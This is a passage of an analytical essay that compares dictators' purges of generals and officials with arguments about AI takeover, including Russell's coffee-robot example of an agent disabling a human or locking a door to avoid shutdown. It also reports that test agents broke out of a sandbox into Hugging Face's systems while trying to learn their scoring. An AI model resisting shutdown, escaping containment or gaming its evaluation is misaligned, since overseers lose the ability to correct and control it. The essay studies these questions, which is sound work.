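In the model, the ruler purges if he saves more than he loses by carrying out the purge. He gains most when the officers are weak now but will soon recover, because they would rather accept a large purge than attempt a coup that will probably fail. When they are unusually strong, he does best to leave them alone, even though he then has the most to fear from them.

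Sudduth's model doesn't cover purges like that of the Red Army. Killing hundreds of officers at once weakens the army immediately, but she thinks any ruler able to do this must already control the police and have finished the struggle she describes. Her model is about how a ruler gets into that position.

### The records of 438 rulers

To test the model, Sudduth needed to know when officers are temporarily weak, and she argues that this is just after a successful coup. An officer will join a plot only if he expects enough others to join, and the coup has just shown everyone that plenty of armed men support the new ruler. As months pass, officers become less sure that he still has that support. So she expects a ruler who took power in a coup to be safest at the beginning, and to purge then.

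Gaafar Nimeiry took power in Sudan in a 1969 coup and then dismissed three of the men who had helped him. One of them, Major el Atta, attempted his own coup. Other officers refused to join him, troops loyal to Nimeiry fought back, and Nimeiry had the plotters executed.

Sudduth collected news reports on all 438 leaders of 111 authoritarian countries from 1969 to 2003 and recorded whether each leader, in each year, removed or demoted people with access to armed force. She counted a removal if the victim was a popular potential rival, had criticised the ruler's policies, or was suspected of plotting. She excluded dismissals for incompetence and punishments of officers who had resisted the coup that brought the ruler to power, since counting these would have biased the results toward her prediction. Of 3,200 leader-years, 320 contained a purge. She then estimated how the chance of a purge varied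 with how and how long ago the ruler had come to power, controlling for national income, military spending, war, the type of regime and earlier failed coups.

The results fit her prediction. In their first year, rulers who had come to power by coup had about a third of the odds of losing power to another coup, and about three times the odds of carrying out a purge, compared with other rulers. Both differences shrank with time, and by the tenth year their odds of purging were only about 1.2 times those of other rulers. Rulers who had come to power in other ways purged least at the beginning, when they were in the most danger.

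This last pattern is the best evidence against panic as the general cause of purges. If rulers purged out of fear, and their fear roughly matched the actual danger, the new rulers most likely to be overthrown should have purged most. Instead, they seem to have waited until it was safer. Fear may well have made them want to purge, but that wish stays the same from year to year while the opportunity changes, so opportunity better predicts when a ruler acts.

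Sudduth didn't measure fear itself. A man who has just led a coup may be terrified because he knows how easily it can be done. That fear could explain why such men purge early, but not why other rulers hold back.

She also tested the idea more generally by estimating each ruler's risk of a successful coup in each year and comparing it with the usual risk in his country. When the risk fell below the usual level, purges became more likely and reached higher ranks. A fall of one percentage point in the risk was associated with about 8 to 11% higher odds of a purge. This support is weaker than it appears because she estimated the risk partly from how the ruler had come to power and how long ago, so the test partly repeats the earlier one.

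Sudduth's data may also leave out some purges that rulers attempted when the danger was high. A list of events could easily record President Bazoum's failed attempt to dismiss the head of his guard as a coup with no purge. If similar attempts in Sudduth's period were recorded that way, purging would seem more typical of safe rulers than it is.

Opportunity doesn't explain everything either, since two rulers with the same opportunity may use it very differently. Critics might say that the kind of man who leads a coup is simply more violent. Sudduth replies that a violent character would last, whereas the effect of a coup fades. But a violent man might purge everyone he distrusts in his first few years and then run out of targets. However, she finds that rulers who had purged more often in the past were, if anything, more likely to purge again. This suggests they did not run out of targets,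 but it is also what we would expect if some rulers purge out of habit.

The larger dataset in *Purging Militaries*, which extends Sudduth's, supports the same conclusion. It contains 1,007 military purges under 566 leaders between 1965 and 2005. In most regions, an authoritarian country had roughly a one in four chance of a purge in a given year. Most leaders never carried out a violent purge, one that involved arresting, jailing or killing officers, but a few did so often. Removing officers seems to be an ordinary part of ruling a dictatorship, while violence against them depends much more on who the ruler is or what kind of trouble he is in.

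### Do purges make coups more likely?

Bove and Rivera studied 114 autocracies between 1950 and 2004 and found that the more purges a regime carried out, the more likely its ruler was to lose power in a coup. They argue that officials who see their colleagues punished unfairly or unpredictably conclude that they could be next, and a coup becomes their last defence. This seems to contradict the structural account, because if purges endanger the rulers who order them, those rulers may not have been acting on calculation.

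The studies disagree partly because they define purges differently. Bove and Rivera use a count, based on *New York Times* reports, that includes only jailings and executions of opponents inside or outside the regime. A ruler who jails street protesters during a crisis therefore counts as purging, and the crisis itself may bring on a coup. They control for strikes, riots and demonstrations, but those are an imperfect measure of how much trouble a regime is in. Sudduth's data cover only people with access to armed force and include quiet dismissals, which give the survivors less reason to fear for their lives.

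The two studies also differ in that Sudduth examines when rulers purge, while Bove and Rivera examine what happens afterwards. Rulers may purge when they are safe and be in more danger a few years later. Bove and Rivera find a clear link between coups and purges two or three years earlier, but not purges the year before. In Sudduth's data, coming to power by coup protects a ruler for about three years.

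That suggests a way to reconcile them. Suppose a new ruler faces a 2% yearly risk of a coup while his officers are still cowed. If he does nothing, the risk will climb to 8% once they recover, but if he purges, it will climb only to 5%. A comparison of the years before and after the purge would show that coups became more likely, even though the purge made the ruler safer than he would otherwise have been. Bove and Rivera don't control for how long a ruler has been in office or how he got there, so their results may include some of this effect.

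Sudduth's own figures don't settle whether purges make rulers safer. In her 2016 article, rulers who purged were somewhat more likely to fall to a coup, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Her later article, *Double-Edged Swords* (2026), reports that military purges in the previous three years reduce the likelihood of a successful removal attempt by nearly 13 percent. If that means each attempt is less likely to succeed, both sides could be right. Suppose a purge raises the yearly chance of an attempt from 10% to 14% but lowers the attempt's chance of success from 50% to 43.5%. The ruler's yearly risk of losing office then rises from 5% to about 6%, because the increase in attempts by angry officers outweighs their lower chance of success.

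Purges also add less to Bove and Rivera's predictions than their conclusion might suggest. They score their model on how well it separates years with coups from years without, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The full model scores 0.849. The score falls to 0.777 when they remove the variable for an elected legislature, and to 0.754 when they remove purges as well. The legislature variable accounts for most of the drop, and autocracies without an elected legislature had almost seven times the coup risk of those with one.

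The replacement test depends on whether a calm ruler would sometimes purge. He would if a purge looked better than waiting, even if it wasn't safe. Bove and Rivera give him good reason to avoid violent and unpredictable purges.

### How purging creates reasons for more purging

A ruler who removes an able general has to replace him, and the safest replacement is often a worse general. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, by Egorov and Sonin, models the ruler's choice of an adviser. The regime is vulnerable in some years, but the ruler can't tell which. He can choose a safe policy, which protects him but leaves him worse off if there was no danger, or a risky one. A more competent adviser has better information about the danger, but an adviser who secretly favours the opposition can tell the ruler that all is well and wait for him to fall.

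A competent adviser is better at choosing when to betray the ruler. Suppose the regime is vulnerable one year in five, and an adviser who is right 95% of the time sees signs of danger and hides them. The chance that the regime really is vulnerable is about 83%, so his betrayal will probably succeed. An adviser who is right only 60% of the time should put the chance at about 27% after seeing the same signs. If he hides them, the ruler will probably survive and find him out. He may dislike the ruler just as much as the first adviser does, but he stays loyal because he can't tell when betrayal would be safe.

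The ruler therefore has to choose between an adviser who can warn him and one who won't deceive him. His choice depends on how bad losing office would be, which in Egorov and Sonin's model depends on whether he has used repression. Whoever wins a struggle for power decides whether to execute the loser. A former ruler who used repression is likely to use it again if he returns, so the winner has more reason to kill him. Repression therefore makes a challenge less likely now but makes any later defeat more dangerous for the ruler.

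Suppose a ruler values office at 100 and a quiet retirement at 0. A purge that cuts his risk of losing office by ten percentage points is worth 10 to him, so he won't carry it out if its drawbacks amount to 15. Once he has killed enough people that his successor would shoot him, losing office is worth −100 to him. The same cut in risk is now worth 20, which outweighs the drawbacks, so he carries out the purge. That gives his successor another reason to shoot him. He also relies on advisers who know less, and their bad advice makes him more likely to blunder into a crisis.

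Egorov and Sonin apply this to Vladimir Putin, who has appointed as many as seven of his former bodyguards to high office and ignored expert advice against invading Ukraine. The example illustrates the model but doesn't test it, because a vain man who disliked criticism might have made the same appointments. The Spanish dictator Francisco Franco brought in competent economic reformers after about twenty years in power, which seems to contradict the model. Egorov and Sonin point out that repression had fallen sharply by then, as their model would require.

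An agent without emotions would share only some of these reasons. It might well prefer a dim adviser to a clever traitor. But if it only wanted to finish a land reform, retirement and execution would be almost equally bad, since either would end its work. Execution would be worse only because a dead ruler can't return to office. So the agent would still have the original reason to purge a rising general, but the reason that grows with each purge would be much weaker.

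### The purge of China's generals

On 24 January 2026 China's defence ministry announced an investigation into Zhang Youxia, the country's highest-ranking general, for unspecified violations of law and political discipline. Zhang was a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission, the body that commands the armed forces. According to Sudduth, Xi Jinping had removed five of the commission's six generals since 2022, including Zhang. Dozens of other senior officers had lost their posts, many of whom Xi had promoted himself.

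Sudduth says that Xi's specific motive remains unclear, especially since observers had regarded Zhang as a close ally. She suggests that the purge may have been preventive. Zhang was respected, intelligent and one of the few Chinese commanders with much combat experience. A general like that who stays in a powerful post long enough gradually acquires followers and connections, whether or not he means to use them, and this creates the same commitment problem.

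The purge also fits Sudduth's argument about opportunity, at least in part. In China a challenge to the leader would normally come from civilians inside the Communist Party, but they would need senior officers to support them or stand aside. Writing in March 2026, she described no such challenge. She argues that when a ruler removes top generals and nobody retaliates, the remaining officers conclude that he is too strong to oppose, which makes him even stronger.

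But in her model, weakness alone doesn't explain a purge. Xi would have gained nothing by purging generals who were going to stay weak, so he must have expected some of them to become more dangerous. Two possible reasons, both guesses, are Zhang's growing influence and Xi's age. Xi was 72, and officers may matter more as a succession approaches.

A purge like this makes it harder for a ruler to win a war. Another victim, Liu Zhenli, had also seen combat, and Sudduth expects China will need several years to train replacements. She notes that Saddam Hussein stopped purging his officers and began promoting them on merit when he realised he might lose his war with Iran, and his army fought much better in 1987 and 1988. China's leaders also promoted more officers with combat experience when they felt threatened from abroad, such as after the United States bombed their embassy in Belgrade in 1999.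 So Xi may not have expected a major war soon, or he may have been more worried about his generals than about their fitness to fight.

Outsiders can't tell whether Zhang plotted against Xi, took bribes, argued with him about policy or did nothing at all. When Xi came to power in 2012, he promised to end corruption in the armed forces, and a corrupt general can also be dangerous. If most senior officers have taken money, an accusation of corruption could be true without explaining why Xi chose Zhang. It would help to know whether equally corrupt officers with no following kept their posts, what Xi's investigators told him before he acted, and whether he would have believed them if they had cleared Zhang.

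## Rulers who faced the same danger and did not kill

Rulers in the same situation can treat their rivals differently, so the situation alone does not determine what they do. Song Taizu and the Hongwu emperor were both Chinese soldiers who founded dynasties with the help of other commanders and had reason to fear those commanders afterwards. According to tradition, Taizu retired his generals in 961 with money and honours. Hongwu, who founded the Ming dynasty four centuries later, had old comrades and tens of thousands of other people killed from 1380 on.

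### The banquet of 961

Taizu, born Zhao Kuangyin, knew how easily an army could change emperors. In the 54 years before he took power, there were five dynasties and 14 emperors from eight families, according to lecture slides on edX. He was a general under the last of those dynasties. In 960, with a child on the throne, the army dressed him in yellow imperial robes and proclaimed him emperor, according to World History Encyclopedia. The officers who had put him on the throne could do the same for someone else.

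In the traditional story, as retold by the magazine The World of Chinese, Taizu invited the commanders of the imperial guard to a banquet, sent the servants away and confessed that he couldn't sleep. When they asked why, he asked whether any of them could refuse if his own subordinates, wanting riches, draped the yellow robe on him. The next day they all pleaded illness and resigned. Taizu gave them ceremonial governorships, great wealth and marriages into his family.

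In the story, Taizu doesn't accuse anyone of disloyalty. He argues that even a loyal general is dangerous, because his troops may force him to rebel.

Modern scholars think the story was probably embellished over time. Liu Liyan (1990) disputes a newer theory about it. Lorge (2017), in *Military Institutions as a Defining Feature of the Song Dynasty*, points out that educated civilians wrote all the surviving records, and that many of them looked down on soldiers. They would have enjoyed a story in which generals give up their power without resistance. Fang (2011), in *How to Develop a Traditional Field?*, gives an example of how such writers supplied motives. The historian Sima Guang wrote that Taizu's successor appointed many examination graduates in 977 to promote civil affairs and restrain the military. Sima was born 42 years later, and Fang thinks this was his own interpretation.

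The comparison with Hongwu depends only on the outcome, which is better supported than the speech. World History Encyclopedia also describes Taizu rotating his top generals and encouraging some to retire. In *从三衙管军地位的下降看宋朝的重文抑武*, a study of the guard commanders' declining status, Shi Lingge (2021) finds that Taizu and the next two emperors gradually abolished the highest guard commands and often replaced the officers below them.

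### Why a pension can work where a promise fails

Retirement can solve the commitment problem between a ruler and a rising general, because the general gives up the strength he can't credibly promise not to use.

In the earlier example, power was worth 100 units, the general lost 10 by attempting a coup and the ruler lost 20 by purging him. Suppose the general gives up his command today for an estate worth 10, and his chance of winning a coup next year falls from 60% to 5%. A coup would now be worth 5 − 10 = −5 to him, so he can't credibly threaten one. The ruler keeps 90, compared with 80 from a purge, and the general has 10 instead of nothing.

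Once a general retires, the ruler no longer has to trust him, but the general is defenceless and has to trust the ruler not to take back his estate. A ruler with more generals to retire has a reason to keep his word. If he confiscates one estate, he gains 10. But if three other generals then refuse to retire, and he loses 20 by purging each of them instead of 10 by giving each an estate, his additional loss is 30. He no longer has this reason once he has retired the last dangerous general. Marriages may help, since a ruler who ruins his daughter's husband also harms his own grandchildren.

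The arrangement also fails if the general stays powerful without his post. If his old soldiers would still follow him and he keeps a 30% chance of winning a coup, he can demand another 20 next year. That leaves the ruler with 70, so the ruler would have done better to purge him. With these figures, the pension is better than a purge only if retirement cuts the general's chance of winning below 20%.

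A prince is especially hard to buy off because his claim to the throne comes from his birth, which he can't hand over. Taizu's brother Taizong took the throne in 976, and people have suspected ever since that he murdered Taizu. Xinmin Weekly (2026), drawing on a biography by Zhang Qifan, describes Taizong as more suspicious than his brother and far more dangerous to his relatives. One of Taizu's sons killed himself, another died young, and Taizong's own younger brother died in fear and distress. Taizong may simply have been crueller, but his title was also doubtful, and he couldn't buy out his rivals' claims.

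A general's replacement may become just as dangerous as he was, so Taizu and his successors also limited the power of the post. According to Lorge, they left the top commands vacant so that no officer could unite the army under him, and kept about half of the imperial troops at the capital. A commander could not legally move troops without the correct tally from the Bureau of Military Affairs, and many officials had to approve its release. Without changes like these, a ruler would have to keep buying off new generals, and ambitious officers would learn that becoming a threat brings rewards.

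Lorge describes how a later Song emperor, Gaozong, used promotion in much the same way. In 1141 he separated three powerful generals from their troops by moving them into the Bureau. All three accepted, since refusing would have looked disloyal. Within a year the court had killed one of them, Yue Fei, even though he no longer had an army.

### Hongwu's purge

Hongwu overthrew the Mongol Yuan dynasty and became emperor in 1368. By 1373 Hu Weiyong was his chancellor, the head of the civil bureaucracy. The China Project's *How a 14th-century purge consolidated imperial power in the Ming dynasty* reports that Hu received a mission from Champa, in what is now Vietnam, and apparently failed to report it. Hongwu accused him of plotting with foreigners to seize the throne and had him executed in 1380. Investigators then searched the government for Hu's associates, and by Hongwu's own estimate about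 15,000 people died. Further purges over more than a decade brought the total above 50,000.

Historians can't establish whether Hu was guilty, partly because Hongwu's government also purged the records of the case. Popular accounts often explain the killing by the emperor's state of mind, and a podcast episode on these years, The History of China's *Ming 3*, is subtitled "I Think I'm Paranoid". The historian Timothy Brook, quoted by The China Project, thinks the real threat to Hongwu was Hu's office. A chancellor made appointments, so he could fill the government with people who owed their careers to him rather than to the emperor.

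Brook's explanation accounts well for Hongwu's decision to abolish the chancellorship, which protected him from every future chancellor much as the vacant commands protected Taizu from future generals. It explains the deaths less well. Hu's appointees were still in their posts. If Hongwu couldn't tell which of them had been loyal to Hu, he had a reason to dismiss many officials, but he would have needed a further reason to kill them and their families.

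### How similar the two situations were

Taizu acted in the second year of his reign, when independent kingdoms still held most of southern China and he had years of war ahead of him. In Shih, Zhang and Liu's model, dictators have to tolerate dangerous lieutenants because they need the lieutenants' skill against threats to the regime. A retired general can return in an emergency, which gave Taizu a reason to keep his generals alive. By 1380 Hongwu had reigned for 12 years. The Mongols still threatened his northern border, but he had already won the wars in which he most needed his old comrades.

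Taizu was also in a weaker position than Hongwu. The guard commanders had just made him emperor, and if he had killed one of them, the others might have replaced him. Hongwu could kill his chancellor with much less risk. Taizu also had to satisfy only a handful of generals, whose power came mainly from their commands, and he could give them estates. Hongwu feared a network that ran through the whole government, and he couldn't have given estates to 15,000 officials.

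We would expect a harsher purge from Hongwu given these differences, even if the two men had the same temperament, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of personality. But the differences don't explain a death toll in the tens of thousands.

### Killing on behalf of an heir

Hongwu may have been protecting his successor. In a traditional story, his eldest son, Zhu Biao, objects to the killings. Hongwu throws a thorny stick on the ground and tells him to pick it up. When the prince hesitates, his father says he is removing the thorns for him. The story may be no more reliable than the one about the banquet, but the timing of the later purges gives it some support. Zhu Biao died in 1392, which left a teenage grandson as heir. The next year Hongwu executed Lan Yu, one of his most successful generals, along with thousands of supposed accomplices.

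Wong and Chan (2021), in *Determinants of political purges in autocracies*, found a similar pattern among the military subordinates of seven founding emperors. Purges were more common in the first few years of a dynasty and towards the end of the founder's life. Wong and Chan infer that ageing emperors worried about their heirs. The emperors were especially likely to execute commanders who had made their names before the dynasty began. They seldom executed relatives, though they were more likely to strip blood relatives of their titles.

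A ruler who didn't fear for his own life could still have reason to carry out a purge like this. Suppose an agent in Hongwu's place were indifferent to its own death and wanted only for Hongwu's grandson to rule. A brilliant general might never dare to challenge the agent but might easily overthrow a boy, so the agent would have more reason to remove the general as its own death approached.

The agent would also have an unusually good reason to kill him, because a dying ruler can't rely on any safeguard he would have to maintain himself. If he left the rival in prison, an inexperienced heir might release the prisoner or lose control of the guards.

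This explanation fits the 1390s much better than 1380, when Zhu Biao was an adult and Hongwu had 18 years left. It also has to account for the power Hongwu gave his other sons. He established more than twenty princedoms, and *Share and Rule*, a study of their intellectual origins, argues that he was trying to build a lasting system. One of those princes, Zhu Di, rebelled after Hongwu's death and took the throne from the grandson in 1402. Hongwu had killed many of the commanders who might have stopped Zhu Di.

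If Hongwu meant the purge to protect his grandson, it failed and may have made things worse. If he cared mainly about his dynasty, it did less harm, since Zhu Di, who displaced the grandson, was also a Ming prince. Taizu's sons also lost the succession, and in both dynasties the throne went to one of the founder's relatives rather than one of his old generals.

### What decides between dismissal, prison and death

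Goldring and Matthews (2021), in *To Purge or Not to Purge*, studied how modern dictators punish the people they purge. They collected records on 572 members of ruling bodies, such as the Soviet Politburo and Chile's military junta, in 16 regimes between 1922 and 2020. They use "first generation" to mean the people who belonged to the ruling body on the day the regime began. For each purged member, they recorded the harshest punishment within three years.

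| | Founding members | Later members |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 145 | 427 |
| Purged | 46 (32%) | 45 (11%) |
| No further punishment | 12 | 16 |
| Exiled | 9 | 1 |
| Imprisoned | 23 | 8 |
| Executed | 2 | 20 |

Goldring and Matthews argue that founding members are more dangerous than later ones, for reasons that would also apply to Taizu's generals. Founding members joined when the dictator badly needed help, so they could bargain for more power. They filled their own departments with people who owed them their jobs. And because they had conspired or fought together, they knew which colleagues were capable and trustworthy. Later members usually depended on the dictator for their positions.

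Rulers executed 20 of the 45 later members they purged but only two of the 46 founders. If they had killed people mainly because they were dangerous, they should have executed the founders most often. Goldring and Matthews think dictators avoid executing powerful colleagues because the survivors may conclude that they are next. President Macías of Equatorial Guinea reportedly had ten of the twelve ministers in his first cabinet murdered. His nephew, the deputy defence minister, feared he would be next, so he overthrew Macías in 1979 and had him shot.

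Leniency can be dangerous too. Angola's president, Agostinho Neto, expelled his interior minister, Nito Alves, from the Politburo but left him free. Alves organised a coup attempt in which his men killed seven hostages from the elite, and Neto then had him executed. Stalin exiled Leon Trotsky, who spent years attacking him in print. Imprisoning a rival keeps him away from his followers without making him a martyr. In Yugoslavia, Tito ended the challenge from within the party leadership by imprisoning Sreten Žujović, who had sided with the Soviet Union against him.

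The statistical evidence for a preference for prison is mixed. After adjusting for age, career and other differences, Goldring and Matthews find that purged founders were clearly more likely than purged later members to be imprisoned rather than executed. They find weaker evidence that founders were more likely to be imprisoned rather than simply dismissed, and no such difference between prison and exile.

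The three-year limit also excludes some killings. Grigory Zinoviev, Lev Kamenev, Nikolai Bukharin and Alexei Rykov were all in the Politburo when the Soviet Union began, and Stalin had them shot seven to ten years after they left it. Counting them would raise the share of purged founders who were executed only to about 13%, still far below the 44% for later members. But their deaths are hard to explain if Stalin killed for safety, because they were much less dangerous by then than when he removed them from power and let them live.

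Goldring and Matthews, in *The Logic of Autocratic Purges*, illustrate their argument with Saudi Arabia, which was not one of the 16 regimes. King Salman dismissed his crown prince, Mohammed bin Nayef, from all his official positions in 2017. The authorities arrested bin Nayef in March 2020. Goldring and Matthews, who regard him as the biggest threat to the succession of the king's son, Mohammed bin Salman, say he was charged with treason. Bin Nayef still had his royal birth and connections after his dismissal. Goldring and Matthews think prison dealt with the remaining threat without provoking the rest of the royal family, which an execution might have done. Reluctance to kill a cousin would have had the same result, so the case doesn't show whether that or concern about the family's reaction restrained bin Salman.

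### How much depends on the ruler

Goldring and Matthews partly tested how much a ruler's personality matters. They repeated their analysis of who gets purged, comparing only people who served under the same leader, and founding members were still at greater risk. So the pattern doesn't arise merely because brutal leaders had more founders around them.

That check removes the differences between leaders in order to study something else, so it can't measure how large those differences are. It also covers who was purged, not who was killed. The earlier finding that a few dictators purge violently again and again, while most never do, suggests that temperament could matter a lot, but those few may also have faced more danger. None of this evidence measures how much of the killing is due to personality when circumstances are the same.

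Natural deaths of rulers could provide a better test, because their timing usually has little to do with the state of the regime. If executions regularly rose or fell after such deaths, while the threats and institutions stayed the same, personality would be a likely explanation. The new ruler would still usually have a weaker hold on power than the man he replaced.

A calm ruler would kill a rival when nothing milder would keep him harmless, as when a dying emperor can't rely on his heir to guard a prisoner. But killing can create new enemies. An executed general's sons have a reason to want revenge, so the ruler may decide that he has to kill them too, whereas a pensioned general's sons risk losing their inheritance if they rebel. A ruler's incentives explain fairly well why he makes a rival harmless, but much less well why he kills one he could have retired or locked up.

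## The objection that takeover fears project human drives onto machines

Every ruler who carried out a purge had evolved human drives. According to the projection objection, people who fear AI takeover wrongly attribute those drives to machines.

Steven Pinker gave the objection its best-known wording in 2015, when he wrote for the website Edge that stories of AI disaster "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". In the same passage, reprinted in *Fear our new robot overlords* (2016), he asked why superhumanly intelligent robots would want to depose their masters or massacre bystanders. In a longer 2019 essay, *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, he argues that intelligence is the ability to find new means to a goal, and that the goal has to come from somewhere else. Human reasoning comes with goals such as dominating rivals because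 natural selection is competitive, he argues, but that is a fact about one species of primate. The essay's introduction quotes him describing despots as products of natural selection acting on "testosterone-sensitive circuits".

Yann LeCun and Anthony Zador made a similar argument the same year in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American. They argue that we tend to confuse intelligence with the urge to win social contests because it helped our ancestors win them. But intelligence doesn't produce that urge any more than horns do. AI systems never went through natural selection, so they never needed a survival instinct, and their intelligence can serve whatever goals we set.

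The argument has four steps:

1. People who fear an AI takeover assume that a very intelligent machine would have a drive to dominate.
2. That drive comes from our evolution as primates, not from intelligence.
3. Machines did not evolve that way.
4. The fears are therefore unfounded.

LeCun and Zador support the claim about evolution with elephants. Female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies, while the males frequently fight for dominance. Since the males are presumably about as clever as the females, intelligence can't explain the difference. That seems right, but LeCun and Zador also say that the males fight because only the strongest get to mate. In their own example, then, the drive appears in the animals that gain from rank. Evolution had to give male elephants an urge to fight because elephants don't plan how to reproduce. A machine that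 could plan might see the advantage of power without having any urge for it.

### What LeCun says now

LeCun has repeated the objection for years. In an earlier post reported by The Decoder, he said that the smartest person in a company doesn't automatically become the boss, and that an urge to dominate drives people up a hierarchy. In October 2026, the French article *Yann LeCun, ex-directeur scientifique de l'IA chez Meta, dit n'avoir aucune crainte* still attributed to him the view that domination comes from human evolution, not intelligence.

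LeCun has added a good deal to it, though. In August 2025 Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, proposed giving AI models "maternal instincts". *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models* (Rogelberg, 2025) describes this as a way to counter the technology's goal to "get more control". LeCun replied that the proposal was a simplified version of his own plan. According to TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts*, he would hardwire AI systems to pursue only the objectives people gave them, within guardrails. The two most important would be submission to humans and empathy, which he compared to instincts or drives in animals. The Decoder lists some simpler guardrails, such as not swinging an arm near people while holding a kitchen knife.

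So LeCun no longer relies only on machines lacking bad drives, but also wants engineers to install good ones. He was already calling for safeguards in 2019, so this isn't a reversal, but it makes his conclusion depend on engineers doing the job properly. It also depends on what they are building. His guardrails are meant for a system that plans by searching for actions that satisfy its objectives, and he says in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) that a pure language model doesn't work like that. He offers different reassurance about language models. Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026) reports that at Sciences Po in Paris in September 2026 he called them very limited and no viable path to humanlike intelligence. In Seoul the next month, he called an AI takeover science fiction and said that today's AI isn't smart enough to control humanity,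 according to *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026). He added that developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers.

Whether a machine is clever enough to take over is separate from whether it would have a reason to. A general too weak to overthrow a president may still have good reason to try. LeCun could be right about present models, and the projection objection could still fail for the better ones he expects people to build.

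In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that incidents like this don't worry him, because the agents were "doing exactly what they’ve been asked to do" and the sandboxes meant to contain them were leaky and badly designed. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems and investigated the attack, reported in August 2026 that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how their test was scored. So software can attack an outsider's computers in pursuit of an assigned task without any drive to dominate, as LeCun's opponents have been saying since 2019.

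### Wanting power for the sake of coffee

When LeCun posted the *Scientific American* article on Facebook in 2019, the computer scientist Stuart Russell objected that the argument for AI risk doesn't assume a drive to dominate. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the exchange. Russell described a toy Markov decision process, a mathematical model in which an agent picks actions to earn as much reward as possible. The agent earns reward only for fetching coffee. A human has a small chance of switching the agent off, and the agent has a button that switches off the human. The best policy is to press the button. Russell stressed that the agent has no hatred, no survival instinct and no desire for power.

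Suppose delivering the coffee is worth 1 to a robot, and a robot that leaves the human alone has a 1% chance of being switched off before it delivers. Leaving the human alone then has an expected value of 0.99, while disabling the human, if the robot can do so safely, has a value of 1. The table adds two complications that Russell's critics raised. It also includes a third option, in which the robot locks the kitchen door so that nobody can reach the switch.

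| | Leaves the human alone | Disables the human | Locks the door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disabling the human is safe | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The human fights back and stops the robot 5% of the time | 0.99 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Designers subtract 10 for harming a human | 0.99 | −9.00 | 1.00 |

The first complication came from Zador, who said that killing people is risky because they retaliate, so a robot that isn't all-powerful would rarely find it the best option. He added that an all-powerful robot could protect itself in countless other ways, such as putting a force field around its off switch. He thought people focus on killing because humans so often resort to it. The table supports him on violence, as do the cases of rulers who left strong generals alone because a purge might have set off a coup.

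Russell answered that he also wants to avoid a robot nobody can ever switch off. Locking the door is harmless in itself, and sending a general to an embassy is kinder than shooting him, but both stop people who could have intervened from doing so. Zador's reply is therefore a good argument against the fear that robots will kill, but a much weaker one against the fear that they will escape control.

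LeCun raised the second complication. He said he understood Russell's argument, but that it only matters in a fantasy world where people are clever enough to design a superintelligent machine and stupid enough to give it an objective with no safeguards. Cars without brakes would cause deaths too, and we put brakes in cars. The AI researcher Francesca Rossi agreed that nobody should build a machine that doesn't know a coffee isn't worth a life. The penalty in the table stops the robot from harming anyone, but not from locking the door, because the designers didn't think of that. They can penalise locked doors too, but then they have to anticipate whatever the robot would do next. Richard Mallah, another participant, doubted that anyone could list all the exceptions, and pointed out that companies have strong reasons to sell AI before it is safe enough.

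The two men drew opposite lessons from Facebook. LeCun said the company had stopped maximising clicks when it saw the harm, which showed that people can replace a bad objective quickly. Russell said this proved his point, because clever people had given a powerful system the wrong objective to begin with. Both are right about Facebook, but its ranking software couldn't stop the engineers from changing it. A ruler purges because he can stop the people who would replace him, so the comparison with purges is about a different situation.

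LeCun's later complaints support Russell on one point. In 2019 LeCun thought one would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to build such a machine without safeguards. In 2026 he told Forlini that many AI laboratories lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity. He also calls the recent incidents totally preventable, which may well be true, but the laboratories failed to prevent them.

LeCun also replied that the robot no longer has a reason to stay switched on once it has delivered the coffee. This is true of any job that ends. An agent that only wants to finish a land reform could retire afterwards. But another participant, Elliot Olds, had given the example of a machine told to make as much money as possible on the stock market, which is a job that never ends.

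Another reply was that people could build a second machine whose only purpose is to neutralise dangerous ones, and that it would always win because specialists beat generalists. Bengio, who was moderating, took Russell to be worried that these guard machines could also go wrong, and would be armed. LeCun compared the guard machines to a police force with authority only over machines. Rulers have tried something similar by creating special forces to protect them from the army. This sometimes works, but in Niger the head of the presidential guard overthrew President Bazoum.

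LeCun conceded that an agent may come to want power as a means, but argued that such derived goals are much weaker than hardwired ones. Otherwise, he asked, why don't orangutans, which are intelligent but not social, try to dominate one another? One possible answer is that an orangutan living alone in a forest has little to gain from ruling others, so someone who thinks power is only a means would expect it to leave them alone. LeCun and Zador themselves note in the *Scientific American* article that male orangutans occasionally fight over females, which is when they do have something to gain.

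Pinker's essay reaches LeCun's conclusion by a different argument. He considers a machine that is told to maintain the water level behind a dam and floods a town, and he finds the story self-refuting. He argues that a machine that clever would understand what its makers meant, because interpreting people's intentions and balancing conflicting goals are part of intelligence. But this is hard to reconcile with his main argument, that being smart is different from wanting something. If the two are different, a machine could understand that its makers didn't want the town flooded and still give that no weight, just as many ministers have known what their ruler wanted and plotted against him anyway.

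The claim that takeover fears assume a drive to dominate is false of Russell's argument, though it may be true of many films. Russell's toy model doesn't show how often a real system would have good reason to seek control, or whether training would produce one that acted on it. According to a review on Alex Turner's blog, turntrout, no one in the exchange realised they should have been debating those probabilities. Zador came close when he compared the killer robot to someone who, asked for two numbers that add up to 4, answers 642 and −638, which is correct but unlikely.

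### A stronger version of the objection

A critic can accept Russell's argument and still deny that purges are evidence for it. Even if the theory doesn't require a drive to dominate, every ruler in the historical record had one, or at least felt ordinary human fear, pride and anger. The record therefore can't show what an agent without those drives would do.

| | Little to gain from a purge | Much to gain from a purge |
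|---|---|---|
| Rulers with human drives | Few purges | Many purges |
| Agents without human drives | No cases | No cases |

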